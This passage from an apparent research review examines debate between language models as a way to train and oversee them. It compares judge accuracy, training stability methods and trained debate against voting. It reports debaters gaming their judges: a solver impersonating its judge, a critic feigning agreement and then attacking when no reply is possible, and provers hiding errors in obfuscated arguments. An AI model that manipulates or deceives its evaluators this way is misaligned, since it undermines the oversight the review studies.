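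A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds mathematics. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on right and wrong answers. A judge that accepted every answer would score only 0.38 if 61% of them were right.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
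| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

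Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as successes for debate, because they compare it with a solver that keeps defending its answer unopposed. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, however, their judge saw only the solution. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, a critique clearly helped in four cases. The fifth, gpt-oss on mathematics, counted as a success only because the solver's continued self-defence had made the judge worse. One critique also did about as well as a full debate, at least when no model was being trained.

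Even the successful judges relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's conclusion without checking it.

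This matters for training because the critics in these tests were free to agree with the solver, so their verdicts were informative. A critic rewarded for defeating the solver soon stops agreeing, as happened in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues. If the judge keeps trusting that critic, it will reject every answer. The critic keeps its advantage over the judge during training only if the judge can tell real errors from invented ones.

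### People as judges

The judges in all these experiments were language models, although the 2018 proposal was meant for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and language-model judges. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as 3D-printed organs. Each judge chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

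| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a lone persuader | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

About 21% of the people switched from the false statement to the true one after a debate, and 4% switched the other way. After hearing from a lone persuader, people became much more confident without becoming more accurate. GPT-5.2 was the only AI judge in the table with a statistically significant gain from debate, and Gemma had a significant loss.

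The 16-point gain in the human result is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The debate group had 92 people, so its 57.6% accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points and may be no better than guessing. The researchers balanced the group so that about half began with a false view of the general topic. That half's accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, perhaps partly because the debate left them unsure. The other half's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, which is too small a change to be statistically significant by itself.

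Most of the AI judges were still far more accurate than the people, probably because they already knew the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks. In the mathematics experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge instead sees the whole problem and needs help finding a mistake. A person without mathematical training might gain more from a clear objection than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did, or might be unable to check the objection at all.

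Groups of people did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote of three people, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards, and weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, perhaps because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

The debaters in this study had no training in persuading their judges, and each person read only one debate. The solver that learned to impersonate its judge did so over a long training run against a single model. None of these studies trained debaters against human verdicts, so we can't tell whether people would resist such tactics for longer or have different weaknesses. Human verdicts would also be too slow and expensive for most training. Kenton's team expects AI judges to supply the rewards while people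 design the debate rules and audit the results.

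## Keeping training stable when every debater is learning

In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge stayed fixed, but each debater's opponent changed with every update. This makes training *non-stationary*, because the same message can earn less reward once the other debater has learned a better reply. Suppose the critic at first checks only multiplication. The solver then does best to show its products and leave out the rest. If the critic later learns to object to missing steps, the solver does better with a longer solution, and some of what it learned earlier now lowers its reward. Collaborative debaters face a milder version of this problem, since a clear explanation earns more reward once its readers have learned to check it.

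### What a steady win rate can hide

In judged debate, the two sides' rewards add up to a constant, so equal progress by both leaves the win rate unchanged. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this in *SPIRAL*, which trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. The model won 52.3% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. Yet 400 steps of this training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. A model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning no games to 62.5% of them, but its reasoning improved less, apparently because it had learned that opponent's weaknesses.

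Debaters can also get worse while their win rates stay steady. If both stop writing anything useful and the judge guesses, each still wins half the time. The debaters may instead cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the opponent's last one until the old strategies return.

Matches between players from different stages of training can help distinguish improvement, decline and cycling. Suppose the early solver and early critic split their debates evenly, and so do the late solver and late critic. If both players have improved, the late solver might beat the early critic 80% of the time, and the early solver might beat the late critic only 20% of the time. If both have got worse, these win rates would be reversed. Cycling players can produce either pattern, depending on which two points in the cycle are compared.

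Kenton and colleagues ran matches between saved copies of their model, pairing each solver with the critic from the same point in training and with critics from 5% earlier and 5% later. Against a given critic, later solvers did better until about 40% of the way through training. Against a given solver, later critics did better for roughly the first 25%. Neither trend continued consistently after that, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

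Matches between neighbouring copies are a limited test for cycles, because cycling players also keep improving against each other's recent versions. The early gains alone could therefore reflect a cycle, but the solver's accuracy was rising at the same time, which suggests real progress. The flat results later in training are better evidence against cycling. A cycle much shorter than 5% of training could still have gone unnoticed, as could one so slow that neighbouring copies hardly differed. Matches between more distant copies would help rule out slow cycles, and would require extra debates and verdicts but no extra training.

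Game theory offers only limited reassurance about cycles. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier analyses that treat debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. If both players learn well enough in such a game, their average play over all of training converges to an equilibrium. The guarantee does not cover the final version of each player, which is usually the one a developer deploys.

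### Computing advantages separately for each role

Even without cycling, a change in which side is winning can disturb the updates. Suppose the judge currently favours the solver. In one debate the solver earns 0.9 and the critic 0.1, and in another they earn 0.7 and 0.3. The table compares advantages computed across all four rewards with advantages computed separately for each role.

| Message | Reward | Advantage, roles pooled | Advantage, roles separate |
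|---|---|---|---|
| Better solution | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| Weaker solution | 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |
| Better critique | 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| Weaker critique | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |

The pooled calculation reinforces the weaker solution and discourages the better critique. As with *MADA-RL*'s critics, the choice of baseline doesn't change the average update, so these errors cancel over many debates, but the updates become much noisier. The variance of the four rewards is 0.10, of which 0.09 comes from the difference between the roles and 0.01 from differences in quality within them.

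Liu, Yu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a running average reward for each role in each game and subtracting it from that role's rewards. Without these averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 200 steps, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed long and the average score rose from 40% to 47%. The comparison run subtracted nothing, which is equivalent to subtracting a single average pooled across roles, because the players' rewards always cancel and that average is zero. The comparison is therefore a fair test of separating the roles.

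*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to games that give rewards during play. For each turn, it adds up the rewards from that point to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of these totals for the player's role.

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, studied teams whose members share one reward but do different amounts of work. Standard GRPO computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ over complete attempts at a question. Agent k may write more messages in some attempts than in others, so the rewards attached to its messages can have a different mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of the agent's update is then multiplied by approximately

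(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

Suppose a team gets four of five attempts right, so μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.4. Its search agent writes one message in each right attempt and four in the wrong one. Half of its eight messages therefore come from right attempts, so μₖ and σₖ are both 0.5. The factor is (0.25 + 0.09) / 0.16, or about 2.1, and the search agent's messages have an average advantage of −0.75. Using μₖ and σₖ instead makes the factor 1 and the average advantage zero.

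In the mathematics team, a solver worked with a verifying agent. In the search team, a verifying agent decided when to call a search agent and an answering agent. Average accuracy with each method was as follows.

| Task and base model | Shared weights, standard GRPO | Shared weights, per-agent | Separate weights, standard GRPO | Separate weights, per-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
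| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

Per-agent advantages helped in every case. The largest gain, from 28.0% to 43.8%, came where standard GRPO had taught the team to stop searching. In that case, using only the agent's own mean gave 39.1%, and using only its own standard deviation gave 42.9%. Feng and colleagues report an overall relative gain of 15.2% on search, but without the one failed configuration it is about 5%. The method also removed most of the sudden jumps in the size of the updates.

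These results apply only when the roles earn different rewards, as in judged debate, or when some agents speak more often in some debates than in others. In a collaborative debate with fixed rounds and a team reward, all agents share a reward and each writes the same number of messages in every attempt. Then μₖ equals μ and σₖ equals σ, so separate advantages change nothing.

### How Kenton and colleagues balanced their game

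Separating the roles is not enough if agents in the same role are responding to different texts. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) raises this objection to GRPO. It considers fixing the earlier messages while training each agent separately, but rejects this because separate runs are inefficient and stop the agents from adapting to one another. It instead compares messages across the whole batch, which avoids the extra runs but mixes questions of different difficulty.

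The random-turn method of Kenton and colleagues, described in the previous section, keeps the earlier messages fixed but still lets solver and critic adapt to each other, because the current model plays both roles and every batch trains both. All the alternatives for a turn belong to one role, so the advantages for the two roles are automatically kept separate.

The drawback is that the model must finish the debate from each alternative, and much of the text it writes isn't used for training. With eight alternatives, the model writes eight solutions and eight critiques to train a solution, then one solution and eight critiques to train a critique. In total, it writes 25 messages to produce 16 training examples.

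This method can't help if one side wins almost every debate, as the critic soon did in preliminary runs without a word limit. Suppose a long critique reduces a right solution's chance of getting each of the judge's eight votes to 5%, and a wrong solution's chance to 1%. A right solution then receives no votes about 66% of the time, and a wrong one about 92%. Most solutions earn the same reward of zero, so the solver has little to learn from.

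Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, with a penalty that grew with the excess. The limit also applied to replies, but not to the first solution or either player's hidden reasoning. Results were similar with all three limits, although each had only one run with the standard prompt. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debates, but the solver's accuracy remained stable. Their experiments don't show how far the limit could rise before training failed.

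The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. A critic can point out in one sentence that 15 × 21 is 315, but showing why a long proof fails may require restating several of its steps. Kenton and colleagues think finding less restrictive ways to balance the game is an essential next step. They tried allowing draws in preliminary experiments, but the results were no better than without a critic.

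Finally, they set the learning rate to a quarter of that used in the run without a critic. With smaller updates, each player has more time to adjust before its opponent changes again, but training takes longer. The solver also trains on only half the batch, so by the simplest estimate it gets about an eighth as much training per step.

Debate's lower learning rate makes the comparison with the run without a critic harder to interpret, because it should also slow reward hacking. Some of debate's apparent stability may therefore come from slower training. Slower training is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because debate also reached a higher peak accuracy. But the three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, and one with the lower learning rate would have made the comparison cleaner.

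### Prover-estimator debate

Careful balancing would not help if dishonest debaters could win by making their errors too hard to find. A debater can split a false claim into many smaller ones and hide the mistake so well that even an honest, capable opponent can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to solve it.

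In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the protocol and try to train models to play it. A *prover* makes a claim and divides it into subclaims. An *estimator* gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim, ideally the one where the estimator is most mistaken, and divides it further. This continues until the subclaim is simple enough for a trusted checker, the *oracle*, to decide.

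Suppose the prover claims that the arithmetic answer is 246 and offers the subclaims 15 × 21 = 315, 3 × 27 = 81 and 12 + 315 − 81 = 246. If the estimator gives the first subclaim a probability of only 0.4, the prover can choose that subclaim and win credit when the oracle confirms it. A dishonest prover that offered 15 × 21 = 305 would have to gain from an estimator that already gives that subclaim a low probability. The estimator can avoid being exploited without finding every mistake, as long as its probabilities are right on average.

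The theorem behind the protocol has two parts. An honest prover with sound subclaims has a positive expected reward. A prover that makes false claims or divides them badly has a negative expected reward if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. Both parts depend on three assumptions:

- The claim has a proof that the prover can divide into steps the oracle can check, without the chain of steps becoming too long.
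- The division is stable, so small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not greatly change the probability of the main claim.
- The estimator plays its best response to the prover's strategy.

Without stability, a prover can hide an error without making the estimator's probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 steps to be true, and exactly one is false, but nobody can tell which. If the estimator gives every step a probability of 0.99, it is accurate on average, yet the conclusion is certainly false.

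### What Guan and Hou found

Guan and Hou used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator began as copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and then trained separately. In each of up to 100 iterations, the estimator learned to reduce its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. For example, giving a false claim a probability of 0.6 contributes a squared error of 0.36. Every fifth iteration also updated the prover with GRPO, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching right answers. Larger language models acted as the oracle.

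Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative. Guan and Hou match these failures to what the theory requires:

| The theory requires | What happened |
|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | The Brier score varied widely, with no consistent improvement |
| Stable divisions into subclaims | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they should have supported |
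| Players that find their best responses | The prover hardly moved from its original behaviour |
| A reliable oracle | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn the incentives at a game's equilibrium through gradient-based training. They add in the abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. But the prover's KL divergence from the original model stayed almost flat, and they acknowledge that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The prover mostly failed to learn any strategy, rather than converging to a bad one.

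This has simpler possible explanations than a conflict between incentives and learning. The prover may have had too few updates, since it was updated every fifth iteration and at most 20 times in total. In the film-quotation experiment of Clay and colleagues described earlier, a 7-billion-parameter model made no progress for 40 steps before it learned the task. A 1-billion-parameter model may also be unable to divide a claim about a long passage sensibly, which would leave little good behaviour to reinforce. And if the oracle's rewards are only weakly related to correctness, the theory's incentives are hardly present.

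Guan and Hou also trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and saw similarly unstable results, which is some evidence that size was not the only problem. However, the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, and a sample from the 3-billion-parameter model still contained subclaims that had little to do with each other. The experiments show that a straightforward implementation fails with small models and a noisy oracle, but they don't rule out success with a capable prover and a well-trained estimator.

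Guan and Hou propose making the oracle reliable first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training both players together. They also suggest limiting subclaims to a few standard forms. They have not tested these proposals, but each addresses one of the failures in the table.

### When winning the argument is the wrong thing to learn

The general claim that good equilibrium incentives can be hard to learn has better theoretical support. Lechner and colleagues study debaters that never see the right answers and must learn from a judge's verdicts how it will respond to their arguments. One player proposes an answer and argues for it, and the other responds.

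In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the proposer can make one of two arguments. The first always leads the judge to the right answer, while the second leads the judge to adopt whatever answer the responder gives. The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the second argument. If it does, and the responder agrees with it, the judge accepts the wrong answer. The proposer then has no reason to change, so both debaters keep giving the wrong answer forever.

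A responder that agrees with everything can be optimal by the usual worst-case standard, because every response loses against a perfect proposer and so no strategy has a better worst case than any other. Lechner and colleagues propose judging the responder by its *regret* instead, which here counts only the losses that some response could have prevented. The responder must then challenge the proposer, and the pair make at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long they play. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably not leave the responder agreeing with everything, because it would sometimes disagree by chance and earn a reward for it.

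Measuring regret isn't always enough, because opposed debaters can each minimise their worst-case regret and still be wrong in half of all rounds. This happens in a second example, where the right answer is obvious for every question except one, and the first verdict on that question settles it. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in this example. Opposed debaters can do badly because winning the argument and giving the right answer remain separate goals. Lechner and colleagues suggest training debaters to cooperate on making fewer mistakes, but a developer without an answer key can't reward that directly.

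Errors by the judge can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. In a third example, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average if every verdict is reliable, but every possible strategy makes at least 150 on average if an average of 100 verdicts are wrong. In general, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the difficulty of the original learning problem. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answers but some of them are corrupted, the number of mistakes eventually grows only about as fast as the number of corruptions.

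These are worst-case results about specially constructed games, and Lechner and colleagues trained no language models. In two of the examples, learning which argument works on one question doesn't help with the next, but a language model can apply a skill such as checking multiplication to many questions. The results still support Guan and Hou's plan to fix the oracle before anything else.

### Sharing weights between opponents

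When one model plays both sides, an update for one role also changes the other. Training a critic to find fault with every solution might make the same model less confident when it writes solutions, or might make it better at avoiding mistakes. The role's prompt helps separate the two behaviours but doesn't guarantee it. Kenton and colleagues mention this interference as a possible drawback of their design but did not test it. Separate weights would prevent it but double the memory needed for the weights.

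The closest tests of separate against shared weights come from cooperative systems, and the results are mixed. With per-agent advantages, separate weights did better in three of the four comparisons by Feng and colleagues, by 0.2 to 2.1 points, and worse in the fourth, by 1.6 points. With standard GRPO, the only severe failure was in a team with separate weights. Yuan and Xie's actor and critic did better with separate weights on the harder mathematics sets. The agents in all these teams had the same goal, so interference between opponents may be greater than in these tests.

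Sharing weights also helps in self-play because, as Liu, Yu and colleagues point out, a model that improves in one role immediately faces a stronger opponent in the other. With separate models, one side could fall so far behind that it rarely wins and has little to learn from.

### The advantage of speaking last

The debater who speaks last can make claims that nobody gets to answer. In the other mathematics experiment, the critic spoke last and learned to make spurious attacks. In a four-turn version, it learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct, then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could not reply. The judge often believed the critic.

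Computing advantages separately for each role removes part of the problem. If speaking last adds 0.2 to the critic's reward in every debate, the critic's average reward also rises by 0.2, so its advantages stay the same. The solver's advantages don't change either. But separate advantages don't help when the critic's final attack works better against some right answers than against wrong ones, because the attack then changes which solutions earn the most reward.

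The researchers who ran that experiment suggested two changes, neither of which they had tested when they reported the result. One was to have both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that neither could respond to the other's. The other was to penalize the critic heavily whenever the solver could show that an objection was spurious. This penalty would require someone to decide which objections were spurious, and a judge that already believes false objections may not be able to.

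Kenton and colleagues tested debates with a reply, which let the solver speak last. The reply helped only with the weakened judge. It changed both who spoke last and how much the judge read, so either change could explain the improvement. Comparing it with a version in which both players write a closing statement of the same length at the same time would help separate the two effects.

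## Trained debate compared with untrained debate and voting

Stable training produces debaters that earn more reward, but higher reward by itself is not a reason to use them. The alternatives are to have untrained models debate, train a model to solve problems alone, or take a vote over independent answers without discussion. Six studies of collaborative debate compare trained debaters with at least one of these.

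### What a fair comparison needs

The trained debaters and the baselines should start from the same base model and have the same amount of training on the task. Untrained debaters are a weak baseline, because a model that gets better at the task will also be more accurate in a debate, even if it hasn't become better at debating. A copy of the model trained alone on the same problems is a better baseline.

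Both sides should also use the same amount of computation to answer a question. Counting answers is a convenient approximation, but it favours debate. Suppose five agents write 1,000 tokens per answer and revise once. They write 10,000 tokens, as ten independent solvers would. But in the second round each agent also reads all five first answers, so the group reads an extra 25,000 tokens. Reading is faster than writing, because a model can process a whole prompt at once, but it still uses computation.

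Finally, the comparison needs a majority vote over as many independent answers as the debate produces. Debate training can improve independent answers too, so the comparison should also include a vote over the trained debaters' independent answers.

A vote on the first answers also helps separate two sources of improvement. Let V be the accuracy of that vote and D the accuracy after debate, so that D − V is the gain from debating. If one model trained for debate and another trained alone, then

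difference in D = difference in V + difference in (D − V)

The first term on the right comes from better first answers and the second from better use of the debate.

The table shows how far each study meets the four conditions.

| Study | Same base model | Equal training on the task | Equal computation per question | Vote over independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues (MAPoRL) | Yes | No, but tests on a new task reduce the problem | Same number of turns | Not in those tests |
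| Liu and colleagues (SDRL) | Yes | Nearly | Equal between debates, but not between debate and vote | Yes, but with too few or too many answers |
| Zhang and colleagues (MARTI) | Yes | Same problems, but separate weights for each debater | Same number of answers | Yes |
| *MADA-RL* | Yes | Roughly, for one rival | Same number of answers | No |
| Estornell and colleagues (ACC-Debate) | Yes | Partly | Untrained agents wrote more | No |
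| Li and colleagues (learned roles) | Yes | No | Same number of rounds | No |

### Gains over untrained debate

Untrained debate is usually the easiest baseline to beat. Estornell and colleagues tested their actor and critic on BoolQ and four other question sets, covering general knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning. The table gives averages over the five sets, calculated from the paper's results after five rounds of debate. The two middle columns are for models that debated after supervised fine-tuning, one with ordinary fine-tuning and the other with fine-tuning on data generated by debates.

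| Base model | Four untrained agents | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on debate data | Trained actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 75.1% | 75.9% | 76.6% | 79.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 70.0% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemma-2, 2B | 70.6% | 72.4% | 73.0% | 72.7% |

The trained pair beat the untrained agents by about five points with Mistral, four with Llama and two with Gemma, although the four untrained agents wrote about twice as many messages. Supervised fine-tuning helped less with the two larger models. With Gemma, the trained pair did slightly worse than the model fine-tuned on debate data, because the pair scored only 51.0% on MMLU, compared with 57.8% for untrained debate. Most of that loss seems to come from the actor, because the trained actor scored only 51.9% with an untrained critic, while an untrained actor scored 56.6% with the trained critic.

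Some of these gains come from better first answers rather than from debating. On BoolQ, the trained actor was already more accurate before it had read any criticism. Estornell and colleagues did not compare the pair with a vote over independent answers.

Li and colleagues, whose agents learn their roles during training, tested seven base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on seven sets of mathematics problems. Three agents debated for two rounds and then voted. The trained agents beat untrained debate in 46 of 49 combinations of model and problem set in the paper's results table, although the researchers report 44 in the text. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be chance, but the individual differences are unreliable. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each set, so two scores near 50% can easily differ by seven points by chance. Some scores, such as 73.77%, are impossible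 on exactly 100 questions, so the number of questions counted must have varied.

In some cases, training mainly recovered accuracy that had been lost through debate. With Llama-3.1, a single untrained agent scored 84.5% on GSM8K, untrained debate scored 72% and trained debate scored 83.6%. On the harder MATH problems, a single Llama-3 agent scored 33%, compared with 16.6% for untrained debate and 19% for trained debate. The study didn't include an agent trained alone on the same problems, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from learning to collaborate. Unlike an ordinary correctness reward, the study's reward measured how similar the response was to the text of the correct answer.

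### Better debating or better first answers?

Liu and colleagues' comparison is more informative because they trained both models by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The model trained with DAPO learned only to solve the problems alone, while the model trained with SDRL also learned from its own conflicting answers. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks for five agents that answer and then debate for one round. The SDRL results are for frequency-based pairing.

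| Base model | Trained alone: vote, then debate | SDRL: vote, then debate | SDRL's lead after debate | From first answers | From debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8%, 33.6% | 34.1%, 35.8% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8%, 52.9% | 54.2%, 57.7% | 4.8 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2%, 53.6% | 56.7%, 61.6% | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, debate lowered the accuracy of the agents trained alone by 0.6 points and raised the SDRL agents' accuracy by 4.9 points. About two-thirds of SDRL's lead therefore came from debating. Both the lead and the part due to debating were larger for the larger models, though three models are too few to establish a trend. Random pairing gave the same accuracy after debate with the smallest model, but accuracy was about two points lower with the other two.

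The averages make the gain look more secure than it is because they weight every benchmark equally. MATH 500 has 500 problems, while the AMC set has 40 and the two AIME sets have 30 each. On the 2024 AIME, the difference between 26.7% and 37.9% is about three problems. If all 600 problems had equal weight, SDRL's lead with the largest model would shrink from 8.0 to about 4.1 points, of which 1.6 would come from first answers and 2.4 from debating. On MATH 500, debate raised the SDRL agents' accuracy by only 0.2 points with the largest model and lowered it by 1.1 points with the 4-billion-parameter model, where agents trained alone lost 3.8 points.

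SDRL also had more training per step, because each step could include as many as 128 debate prompts on top of the 256 ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a 4-billion-parameter SDRL model after 125 steps instead of 200, which took less computation than the full DAPO run. Its first answers were slightly worse, scoring 51.8% when combined by voting, compared with 52.8% for the DAPO model. After debate, the SDRL model scored 55.8% and the DAPO model 52.9%. Since the SDRL model's first answers gave it no advantage, this is some of the best evidence that training can improve debating itself.

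Prompting the 4-billion-parameter agents to reflect on their answers or verify each step lowered both models' scores after debate compared with the ordinary debate prompt, but the SDRL model still scored higher than the model trained alone. The SDRL model scored 51.4% with the reflection prompt and 49.1% with the verification prompt, while the model trained alone scored 44.0% and 43.6%.

*MADA-RL* gives a less encouraging result. All the models in this comparison started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and baselines trained alone filled all six generator and critic roles. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Post-debate scores are the critics' average accuracy, without a vote.

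| Training | One answer alone | After debate | Tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.1% | 39.9% | 30,221 |
| *MADA-RL* | 36.7% | 41.9% | 33,818 |
| STILL-3, adapters only | 36.3% | 41.3% | 33,865 |
| DeepScaleR, all parameters | 39.3% | 44.3% | 25,522 |

Training raised accuracy after debate by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 3.0. About 0.6 points of this came from better generators, which leaves about 1.4 points for better debating. But DeepScaleR, which was trained alone with no debate, gained nearly as much from debate as *MADA-RL* did, 5.0 points compared with 5.2.

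DeepScaleR's final score was higher, but its developers updated 16 times as many parameters and used a much larger dataset, so the comparison is not a fair measure of the method. The adapter version of STILL-3 is a closer match. It was trained to solve problems alone, using the dataset that *MADA-RL* also drew on, and had somewhat more trainable parameters than the six debaters combined. After debate, it scored only 0.6 points lower than they did, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.5 to 1.7. This comparison gives no clear evidence that role-specific debate training was better than training to solve problems alone. The intervals cover only randomness in generating answers, not variation between training runs.

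The gain from the first round to the second may come from a form of voting. Each critic sees three generators' answers, and a critic that always copied the most common answer would be as accurate as a vote whenever two generators agreed. Comparing individual generators with critics can't rule this out. *MADA-RL* acknowledges that it has no voting baseline with a matched computation budget and calls this the most informative comparison still to be made.

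### Trained debate against a vote

In MARTI, Zhang and colleagues compared two agents that each answer and then revise once, producing four answers in total, with a vote over four independent answers. The table gives average accuracy on AIME, AMC and MATH 500.

| Training and method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one answer | 16.0% | 27.9% |
| Untrained, vote of four | 20.4% | 34.9% |
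| Untrained debate | 19.5% | 30.8% |
| Trained alone, one answer | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| Trained alone, vote of four | 30.0% | 40.5% |
| Trained for debate | 32.1% | 45.6% |

Before training, the vote beat debate with both models, as it usually did in the tests by Choi and colleagues. After training, debate beat the vote by 2.1 points with Llama and 5.1 with Qwen. The Qwen debaters also beat a vote over six answers from the model trained alone, which scored 42.9%.

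Training the Llama debaters together raised their score by 12.6 points over untrained debate. But training the model alone raised its voting score by 9.6 points, so most of the apparent benefit of debate training was probably greater skill at mathematics. The remaining difference is small. On AIME it is half a problem, and on MATH 500 the scores were 53.6% and 50.6%, each with a standard error of about two points.

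The Qwen result is stronger, but the comparison still gives debate two advantages. The debaters read each other's answers, which takes extra computation that the answer count leaves out. Each debater also has its own weights, while the voters are copies of one model. Two separately trained models tend to make different mistakes, which would also help a vote. A vote over answers from two models trained separately, without debate, would show how much the debate adds.

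The Qwen result also depended heavily on the reward. With a plain correctness reward, the trained debaters averaged only 36.6%, which is worse than one answer from the model trained alone. With MARTI's shaped reward they reached 45.6%. Let R be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let Q be the agent's average correctness in earlier turns. The shaped reward adds a multiple, α, of one of two terms:

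margin term = R − Q

quality term = Q × R − (1 − Q) × (1 − R)

The margin term and the quality term have the same effect on the average update, which is to multiply the reward for a right revision by 1 + α. The quality term simplifies to R + Q − 1, and, as with the correction bonus, the part of each term that depends only on earlier answers doesn't change the average update. Zhang and colleagues describe the two terms differently, presenting the margin term as a reward for improvement and the quality term as a reward for consistency.

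Giving more weight to revisions could help, but a nine-point gain from it is surprisingly large. The gain could also come from large variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues report one figure for each configuration, without error margins, so it isn't clear how much of debate's five-point lead over the vote would remain if training were repeated.

They also trained three copies of DeepScaleR, which scored 82.1% after one revision, against 78.6% for a vote over six answers from a model trained alone. However, both models trained on questions from the AIME test itself, so the scores don't show how well the method works on new questions. The models weren't given the answer key and were rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer. Three untrained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, another small reasoning model, did almost as well, scoring 81.8% after debate, against 75.9% for a vote over six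 answers. Untrained debate can evidently beat voting with some models, although Zhang and colleagues write that voting did better for both kinds of model they tested.

For SDRL, the main comparison between debate and voting is less even, because the debate uses ten answers and the vote uses only the first five. Results for the 4-billion-parameter model with different numbers of agents allow a more even comparison.

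| Agents | Trained alone, vote | Trained alone, debate | SDRL, vote | SDRL, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49.6% | 50.5% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| 7 | 51.6% | 52.7% | 51.0% | 57.1% |

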